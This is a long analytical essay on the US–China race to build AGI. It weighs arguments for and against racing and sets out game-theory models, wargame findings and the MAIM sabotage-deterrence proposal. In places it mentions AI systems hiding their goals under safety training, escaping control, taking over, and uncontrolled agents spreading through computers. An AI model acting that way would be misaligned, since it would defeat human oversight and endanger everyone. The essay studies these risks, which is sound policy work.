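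That change fits their warning that a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Arbel and Tokson likewise say that the idea of a race has created a security dilemma. On this view, premise 2 is wrong to treat the rival's choice as fixed.

The premise is stronger if the "someone" is a company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would keep competing even if China dropped out, and a government that chose restraint would have to restrain them too. So the premise is a weak prediction about China, but a better description of what happens if nobody sets limits.

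### Would a rival's victory be worse?

Amodei gives the fullest argument that winning the race would bring security. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. With AI, a ruler could read every message, identify dissidents before they organise, and send autonomous drones against them. If one country's armed forces also had the only such AI, Amodei thinks other countries would have no more chance against it than mice in a war with humans. He thinks this is most likely to begin in China, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

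Katzke and Futerman partly agree, since they too would prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China or Russia, provided that the United States stayed a liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state's self-interest is separate from what is good for the world. Any government could find a rival's victory dangerous, and Beijing can use premise 3 against Washington. When both sides believe the premise, each has a reason to speed up, but neither learns from it how to become safe.

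Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, objects that the comparison leaves out a third outcome, in which the machines win. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In his view, the entente would almost guarantee that China raced as well, and both sides would then neglect safety to save time.

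He gives several reasons for expecting control to come too late. Most work on making language models safe trains them to avoid saying harmful things, which may leave whatever goals they have unchanged. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his opinions. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, programming tools and other software, and considers research on controlling such combinations very primitive. He adds that AI companies spend far less on control than on capability. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company with a good plan should want its competitors to have it, because losing the race to a controlled AGI would be better for the company than losing to an uncontrolled one.

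These reasons make his forecast plausible but can't prove it, because nobody has yet built the system needed to test it. Amodei also takes loss of control seriously, but expects to avoid it. So two people can agree that a dictator with obedient superintelligence would be a catastrophe and still disagree about racing, because only one of them thinks a developer will probably be able to make the system obey.

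Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if they hold back. The leaders consider the result equally bad whether China dominates them or loses control. A state that cares only about its own survival would build the system because that carries the lower risk. But the example assumes that building it creates no other danger. If the project also brought a 15 percent chance of a disastrous war (a figure invented here), the combined risk would be about 24 percent, and holding back would be safer. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how rivals would react.

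Tegmark's alternative is to build "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He thinks it could provide most of what people want from AGI, such as new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and would not allow an AGI system until its developer had shown, with numbers, that it was safe enough. The United States and China would later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. Both would end up far richer than if one of them had gained all the world's power.

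The hard part of this plan is maintaining control, because a system that obeys its user could help that user build one that obeys nobody. The standards would therefore have to limit what even obedient systems may do. Each government would also have to believe that tool AI was enough to keep it safe from a rival that secretly went beyond it.

### How long would a lead last?

Trump's unexplained estimate of a year or more could mean several things. One possible measure is how long a rival takes to match a particular advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, as Arbel and Tokson recount. That gap measures how fast one company copied one method it already knew to work. It doesn't show how many copies of a model each country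 can run, or how well each country's army and factories use them. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects other states to stay close behind the Americans and to be short mainly of computing power. The United States could therefore have a lead of a few months in methods and a longer one in computing power.

Arbel and Tokson believe that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals advance too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 largely secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Companies can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.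 Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation.

A state could also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, where only a developer at level five can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. They write that people generally place AI companies at level two or three, and that a few months of quick fixes would hardly get them to four or five. If that is right, a developer could lose years of work in one theft.

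Some technological leads have lasted much longer. For decades, only a few countries or companies have been able to make stealth aircraft or the most advanced machines for printing chips. These leads rest on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that engineers don't write down. This favours the entente, which tries to hold its lead by controlling chips. Arbel and Tokson also think a lasting lead would have to rest on chips, data centres and power. Another advantage of chip controls is that they slow the rival, which widens the lead without the leader having to speed up. But a rival with fewer chips may still be able to run a dangerous system on a smaller scale.

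The hope that a leader will use its lead to slow down also depends on somebody deciding to do so. Brundage reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does. He also notes that companies sometimes held new models back for many months in the past, whereas outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks. He attributes some of the change to better procedures and the rest to competition.

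Governments have been little more patient. Trump believed the United States led by a year or more and still refused to slow down. His Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A lead gives a country or company time, but it will probably use that time to extend the lead unless an institution is willing and able to halt development.

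### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist known as Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then declares an emergency and starts its own programme, now knowing that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it. Gwern lists Washington's options before China catches up: launch cyberattacks on Chinese laboratories, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, share the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive.

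Better advice from an AGI won't help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work, so supporters can't answer the question by saying that the AGI will think of something. Gwern's historical parallel is the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Hitler and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project. The mathematician John von Neumann later favoured a nuclear attack on Moscow before the Soviets could build their own bomb. In theory, an attack could have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to launch one, so the monopoly ended.

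Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion. They argue that because the race has no finish line, the only way to win it for good is to disable the competitor permanently. The winner could conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. If policymakers mean this by winning, they should tell the public, though most of them have probably not considered what winning would require.

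Aschenbrenner and Amodei would each offer the loser a share of the benefits in return for giving up the contest. This plan is more humane than conquest and is perhaps the best reply to Gwern. But it still depends on the threat of force, because the loser agrees only when it can no longer compete.

The bargain is also hard to trust. A state that gives up its AI programme will depend on the winner's goodwill for as long as the arrangement lasts, and a future American president could change the terms. Nobody can hold the winner to its word if it has a decisive advantage, and if it has no such advantage, the loser may prefer to refuse the bargain and catch up.

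### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and above all want to survive. They argue that if so, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it. To win, a state would have to get past three dangers in succession.

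The first is war between great powers. If an American project could end China's ability to retaliate, China has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or possibly small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. In one war game about an AI race, players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. War games reflect their designers' assumptions, so this result shows that such a reaction is conceivable but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

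Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival may not have understood what superintelligence means. Then it isn't racing, and the reason to race against it disappears.
- The project may stay secret. But it would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, and spies learned key facts about even the Manhattan Project.
- The rival may think that it has a good chance of winning. Then the race must be very close, and no one has time to spare for safety.

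A leader may not be able to use its lead to slow down, because a small lead leaves no time for caution and a large one gives the rival a reason to attack. Security measures create a similar problem. The rival can keep pace if its spies can steal the work, but it may turn to force if they can't. Concentrating the project in one heavily guarded place makes theft harder but also makes the project easier to bomb.

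The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply a higher risk. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers. And if it gives a decisive advantage because it improves too fast for rivals to react, its makers also have little time to learn how to control it, and competition shortens that time further.

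The last danger is to liberal democracy, which the race is supposed to protect. A few people in a company or security agency would control a system that could overpower the rest of their country as easily as it could overpower China, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, so a safe system would have to refuse one too, and designing it to do so is a political, legal and technical problem. A race would force the developers to work quickly and in secret, with no public say in the result.

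The argument is strong against people who hold premise 1 in its full form, but much weaker against those who want a broad technological lead and don't expect a single system to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish a general American advantage in technology from a race to superintelligence.

The prediction of war is the least certain part of the argument. A Chinese attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. The Soviet Union did not attack during the American nuclear monopoly, but it could reasonably expect to catch up. A state that expected to be helpless forever might take greater risks.

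Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same.

### Why better safety research may not be enough

Supporters of racing can reply that safety research depends on fast AI development. Researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and advanced AI might do much of the research itself. Slowing down would then delay both solutions to safety problems and the benefits of AI, including cures for diseases.

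Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address this question by listing five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AI could take over. People could use an obedient AI to seize power. A state could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could add up until societies collapse. Finally, people could hand over so many decisions to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, that they no longer control their institutions.

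Solving alignment would directly remove only one of the five dangers, takeover by a misaligned AI. The other four could happen with systems that do exactly what their operators want. Dealing with them takes laws, agreements and public debate, and faster computers don't speed up parliamentary deliberation much. These dangers also persist after someone builds AGI, so a country could win the race and still suffer a catastrophe ten years later.

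Their other argument is about the value of safety research during a race. It uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle its most capable system. Suppose its safety methods work up to capability level 6, its best system is at level 5, and tests suggest the next will reach level 7. That warning is useful only if the developer can stop and wait until its methods improve.

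Speed also reduces what researchers can learn from each generation of models. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half the time to study each generation and use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it. This is a good reply to the claim that safety research needs the most advanced systems, but it assumes that the number of safety researchers stays about the same. A government that doubled both the pace of development and the effort on safety could make up for some of the lost research time, though competitors under pressure tend to move people away from safety work.

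Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't know how a country should respond if its rival were certain to race whatever the country did. But they think this certainty is unrealistic, because a country can influence its rival through its own restraint, through threats or through cooperation. Their case against racing therefore depends on how well those alternatives work.

### Would a faster race be safer?

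Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 volume that a faster race could be more stable, whereas most critics of racing assume that speed is dangerous. She believes the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster race would shorten that period, leaving fewer chances for a fatal misjudgement. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other between 1945 and 1962, when they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

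Kreps also expects AGI to help. She sees it mainly as a tool for prediction, which could show a president how a blockade would affect the other side's domestic politics, or how likely a proxy conflict was to spread. If rival governments used systems with common standards for testing and for presenting results, their forecasts might become more alike, and the governments would misread each other less often. Under her proposal, governments and companies would run their own systems rather than share a single world system, and they would take part out of self-interest.

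Brundage argues the opposite in the same volume. He says competitors will cut corners because AI is hard to make safe and coming first has advantages. One crisis he expects is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other too fast for people to step in before serious harm is done. He also fears an attack by a state that thinks its rival is weeks away from an overwhelming capability. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and build the contacts that made them work. In AI, he writes, the situation could change within weeks or months.

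Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period long enough to be worth shortening. Brundage forecasts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period is nearly over, and going faster would shorten it by months at most while leaving less time for testing.

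Kreps's argument also depends on openness. She assumes that governments can follow their rivals' progress through published test results and the size of their computing facilities, and she admits that a state that reveals its work may lose out to one that hides it. A country that believes the race could bring a decisive advantage has the strongest reason to hide its work. A fast, secret race would produce the confusion she fears sooner. If rivals could see each other's progress, much of the uncertainty would disappear at any pace, and a slower pace would leave more time for the safety work Brundage wants.

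## Would rivals hold back if both understood the risks?

Two governments can agree that a race is dangerous and still keep racing, because each has to guess what the other will do. Katzke and Futerman think trust would be enough to stop them. A more pessimistic view is that each would race even if it were certain the other had stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to state this disagreement exactly.

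### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the pessimistic view, rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game in 1950, according to Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

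The table applies the game to two countries in an AI race. The scores are invented, higher is better, and Country 1's score comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Country 1 therefore races in either case. Country 2 reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

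Game theorists usually call a trust dilemma a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The next table uses the scores from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, except that a country that races alone gets 2 instead of 4.

| Trust dilemma | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
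|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Country 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a country that holds back alone gets 0. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

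The scores also determine how much Country 1 must trust Country 2 for holding back to be the better choice. Let q be the probability that Country 2 holds back. In the trust dilemma, Country 1's expected score is 3q if it holds back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it races. Holding back is better if q is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected score from racing is 1 + 3q, which is always one point more than from holding back, so Country 1 does better by racing even if it is certain that Country 2 will hold back. Good evidence of what the other is doing may therefore be enough for governments in a trust dilemma, but those in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties or rewards that change the scores.

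Outside observers cannot easily tell which game two racing countries are in. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* places the United States and China in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. That fear would produce a race in either game, so telling the games apart requires knowing what each country would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

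### What would make a country accelerate?

Abraham and colleagues built a model of the race in which either game can arise. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four quantities:

- A is the value of being first, including the benefits of using AGI as well as inventing it.
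- B is the value of being second, which is positive because the second country can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to both countries if at least one of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

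Holding back in this model means developing AGI at the baseline pace, so both countries still build towards it. The last column of the table uses A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3.

| Who accelerates | Country 1's expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5A + 0.5B | 7 |
| Only Country 1 | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8.2 − c |
| Only Country 2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 5.8 − c |
| Both | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 7 − c |

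Suppose Country 2 holds back. Country 1 gains by accelerating if (1 − x)A + xB − c is greater than 0.5A + 0.5B. Moving the terms around gives the condition for a prisoner's dilemma:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what acceleration adds to a country's expected prize: the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference between the prizes for first and second place. In the example, this is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If c is less than 1.2, each country accelerates even when it knows the other won't. If c is more than 1.2, the game has the structure of the trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

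If Country 2 accelerates, however, c no longer affects Country 1's choice, because Country 1 faces the shared danger whatever it does. Accelerating still improves its chance of winning. It gets 7 − c by accelerating and 5.8 − c by holding back, a difference of 1.2 no matter how large c is. A country that is certain its rival will race therefore races too, even if it fully understands the risks.

The model also implies how much trust restraint requires, although its designers do not calculate this. Accelerating always adds 1.2 to a country's expected prize, but it brings the extra loss c only if the rival would have held back. If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected extra loss is qc. Restraint is therefore better when q, the country's trust in its rival, exceeds 1.2/c.

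| Shared cost c | Payoff if both hold back | Payoff from accelerating alone | Probability of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.2 | No probability is high enough |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6.7 | More than 80% |
| 2 | 7 | 6.2 | More than 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 2.2 | More than 20% |

So a shared understanding of the risks can help a great deal. When both governments believe c is high, each can hold back despite serious doubts about the other. But they still need some grounds for trust, however high c is.

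Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma and RAND's prisoner's dilemma therefore differ in how large c is compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman consider c very high. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate it, but expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. This expectation is a judgement about present politics, which the equations can't confirm.

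Whether restraint is stable depends as much on the prize as on the danger. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, second place might be a disaster. The model requires B to be positive, but the same arithmetic works with negative numbers. With B at −20, acceleration adds 6 to the expected prize, so restraint would be stable only if c exceeded 6. If the loser could copy the technology quickly and B rose to 8, acceleration would add only 0.4. People who expect the winner to dominate and people who expect rivals to catch up can therefore agree about the risks but disagree about whether restraint is possible.

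### Could a threat to accelerate later keep both sides cautious?

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so they may be able to punish a rival that breaks its word. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because no one can be punished afterward. Both know this in the round before, so cooperation fails there too, and so on back to the first round.

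Because AGI's arrival ends the game, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a pace in each round and give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in that round. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns such as profits from weaker AI.

The following example uses invented returns. It keeps the earlier numbers and sets c at 1, which makes a single choice a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, each country earns 1 if both hold back and 0.8 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, so the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns on average.

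If both countries hold back throughout, each can expect 7 from AGI and 9 from the interim rounds, or 16 in total. If one could accelerate throughout while the other never reacted, it would expect 20.7, so restraint would fail. But suppose each promises to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does, which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy. A country that breaks the agreement then gains in one round but loses afterwards, for a total of just under 14, so holding back is better.

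If the chance of AGI arriving in each round rises to 90 percent, holding back is worth about 7.11 and breaking the agreement about 7.24. The threat of punishment no longer deters rivals from breaking the agreement, because the game will probably end before the punishment does much harm. In this model, rivals have a better chance of holding each other to a slower pace when AGI is still some way off.

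When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the main condition for mutual caution in the model is that both countries earn more in the meantime by being cautious than by accelerating together. If faster development brings everybody more revenue, threatening to accelerate is hardly a punishment. The threat also works only if each country can notice when the other accelerates, so it depends on verification, meaning ways to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

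### What if the rivals see different risks?

The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the benefits and risks alike. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limits, and it may be the most important one for mutual restraint, because one government that doubts the danger is enough to keep both racing. Suppose, with A, B and x as before, that Beijing puts the shared cost at 5 and Washington puts it at 0.5. Washington will accelerate regardless of what Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it believes the result will be terrible.

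Even two worried governments could fail to hold back if neither knows that the other is worried. Beijing would have to believe that Washington takes the danger seriously, and that Washington thinks Beijing does too. Public statements are poor evidence of concern, because a government that plans to race also benefits from persuading its rival to be careful. Trump's public dismissal of the dangers would make it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington is worried, whatever his officials think in private.

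The two countries may not be pursuing the same goal either. Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about putting them to use. If China can get most of what it wants by adopting AGI that somebody else invented, it has less reason to race to be first. It would still have reason to race if it feared what the United States would do with a lead.

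Another simplification is that c stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that c is 1 if one accelerates and 3 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates would then get 4.8 by holding back and only 4 by accelerating too. But if its rival held back, it would still prefer to accelerate and get 7.2 instead of 7. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Each might try to look so committed to racing that its rival gives way, and if both succeed, they get the worst result.

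The model also assumes that governments decide how fast their companies work, that there are only two competitors, and that speed always improves the chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a rushed project might instead cause small accidents, a public backlash and a delay. That would raise x and make racing less attractive. In the model, c also applies only when somebody accelerates. Tegmark and others who expect any AGI built with present methods to escape control would say that the baseline pace carries much of the same danger, so mutual restraint in the RAND sense would be far from enough.

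### Does it help to know who is ahead?

A government can understand the danger of AI without knowing how far its rivals have got. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how knowing both affects a race. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the team chose. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

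Every team in this model understands the risk perfectly and accepts some of it to win. How much it accepts depends on enmity, which is how much a team would mind a rival's safe victory. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, to 1, where it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the team that is behind can drop all its precautions to catch up, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The average lead between two such teams is one third,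 so making capabilities public raises the average chance of disaster from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

Ignorance helps here because a team that doesn't know its position can't cut precautions to close a particular gap. Once a team knows its lead is tiny, it cuts almost all its precautions. Lower enmity also makes the race safer. If enmity falls to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can keep its safety level at 0.4, because the other team would now rather lose to a fairly safe AI than win with a very unsafe one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding more teams can raise the danger.

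This result conflicts with Kreps's view that ignorance of rivals' progress is the main source of danger. The race model leaves out wars that begin with a misjudgement. It also leaves out agreements, and rivals who want to keep an agreement need to know what the other side is doing. Publishing test scores could worsen an unrestrained race but help two governments that had already agreed to slow down.

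### When do cautious developers lose out?

The time left before the race ends also affects whether caution persists among many competing developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to imitate whichever behaviour earns the most. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

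When the prize is close, developers as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times faster a developer goes by cutting corners. If s is 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent, the risk at which the expected loss cancels the gain in speed. But safe conduct spreads through the population only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent for the same s. The second threshold is much higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it competes against a safe one, which encourages others to copy it.

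When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, yet unsafe conduct takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is useful within it. In a short race, the thresholds stay the same even if some developers begin safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. The zone grows with more competitors, because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

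When the prize is distant, safe conduct does much better. Han and colleagues find that governments should encourage more risk-taking under some conditions, and that safety rules could do harm below the 33 percent threshold. That advice makes sense for a failed product or a bankrupt company but fits badly with the possibility of human extinction, because the model treats a disaster as only the loss of what developers have earned.

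### Would the rivals sabotage each other?

In the models discussed so far, the countries could choose only how fast to develop AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models what happens when the United States and China can also interfere with each other. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so they sabotage each other.

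Root then adds repeated rounds, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the competition worse and the relationship less stable. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repetition can support restraint. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on what the players can do to each other during the game.

The prospect of restraint improves when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation to prevent proliferation. Both RAND models thus lead to a similar conclusion, that for rivals to hold back, both governments must believe the shared danger outweighs what each would gain by acting alone.

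### What do people do when they play the race?

Exercises with human players can reveal things that equations leave out, such as confusion, persuasion and deceit, but their value depends on their design. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes analytic wargames, which resemble scientific experiments, from games meant for teaching or exploration. In an analytic game, the designers control the conditions and run it often enough to test a hypothesis. When a game runs only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players reach their decisions, according to War on the Rocks. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study of a simulated US–China crisis, says that small samples and limited generalisability are familiar problems in wargaming.

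Intelligence Rising, an exploratory game about the AI race, has an unusually long record. Players, usually in four teams, play governments and technology companies that are all trying to develop "radically transformative AI" (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators about the patterns they remembered.

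The games' facilitators reported that companies generally began to race. The companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. The teams then tended to form an American and a Chinese bloc. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events.

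Players did agree to slow down and work on safety, but usually only under pressure from a government, through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Even then, they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Yet good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. This looks much like a trust dilemma in which people can see the better result but often fail to reach it.

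The facilitators' own opinions also changed. They became more worried that the race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" it, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees as critical for both democratic and non-democratic governments. In terms of the RAND model, such a guarantee raises B, the value of coming second, and so reduces the reason to race. But the guarantee would have to hold after one side had won, and Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's offers to the loser face the same difficulty.

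These games, like other war games, are weak evidence of how likely a war is. Each game begins with competitors trying to reach advanced AI, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The players also don't bear the consequences of a war they start. The findings come from the memories of people who ran the game, and there was no comparison group that played under different rules. The 43 games do show that people who understand the value of an agreement can still cheat on it.

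RAND runs exercises on what American officials should advise in a crisis. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants discuss what to recommend to the president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for help, claiming it has already reached AGI.

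The participants responded to the same reports in opposite ways. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though some options could make a crisis with China less stable. They also saw a need to act faster than the government's usual procedures allow.

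This pattern is close to what the RAND model predicts, since the participants' advice followed their estimates of the danger and the prize. Six runs are too few to show how often real officials would choose either course, and the participants were all considering the American side. They also faced a difficulty that the model assumes away, because they first had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim, and they disagreed about what counted as AGI and how much time they had. The danger is much more visible in another RAND scenario, where a cyberattack turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computers. In Two Moonshots, nothing has gone wrong yet, so the advisers have to weigh a known rival against an accident that may never happen.

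## Can threats of sabotage keep the race stable?

In Root's model, rivals sabotage each other because they have failed to cooperate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could instead restrain them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. Under their scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it could succeed. Because every state knows this, none dares to try.

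### Why would a state sabotage its rival?

Katzke and Futerman argue that China would have reason to attack an American project that could end China's ability to retaliate, and they see this as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that China would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system, so it has reason to act whether or not they keep control. They want governments to make the threat of sabotage so clear that nobody starts such a project.

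They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with the dominance doctrine that a small lead would then grow quickly. People would also supervise very little of the work, so a recursion would be a likely way to lose control. Even allies of the country running the recursion would have reason to worry.

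Sabotage could range from mild to severe, in a sequence that strategists call an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage and then interfere covertly, for instance by spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks would come next, and then possibly physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a warning and a chance to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks.

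The idea of stopping dangerous AI by force is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. These strikes would enforce an existing agreement between states, whereas MAIM can begin without one.

### What would keep the threat stable?

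Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM could be stable but needs careful maintenance. Governments would have to tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond at each stage. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. One proposal is to have an AI inspector read a project's code and report only whether it complies with the rules, which would protect trade secrets. A state could use its ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand such inspections.

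MAIM also requires projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues advise developers to protect their models from terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider protection against a superpower extremely difficult and much less important. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), argues that a supporter of MAIM should therefore not want data centres to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can get in through the network has less need to use missiles.

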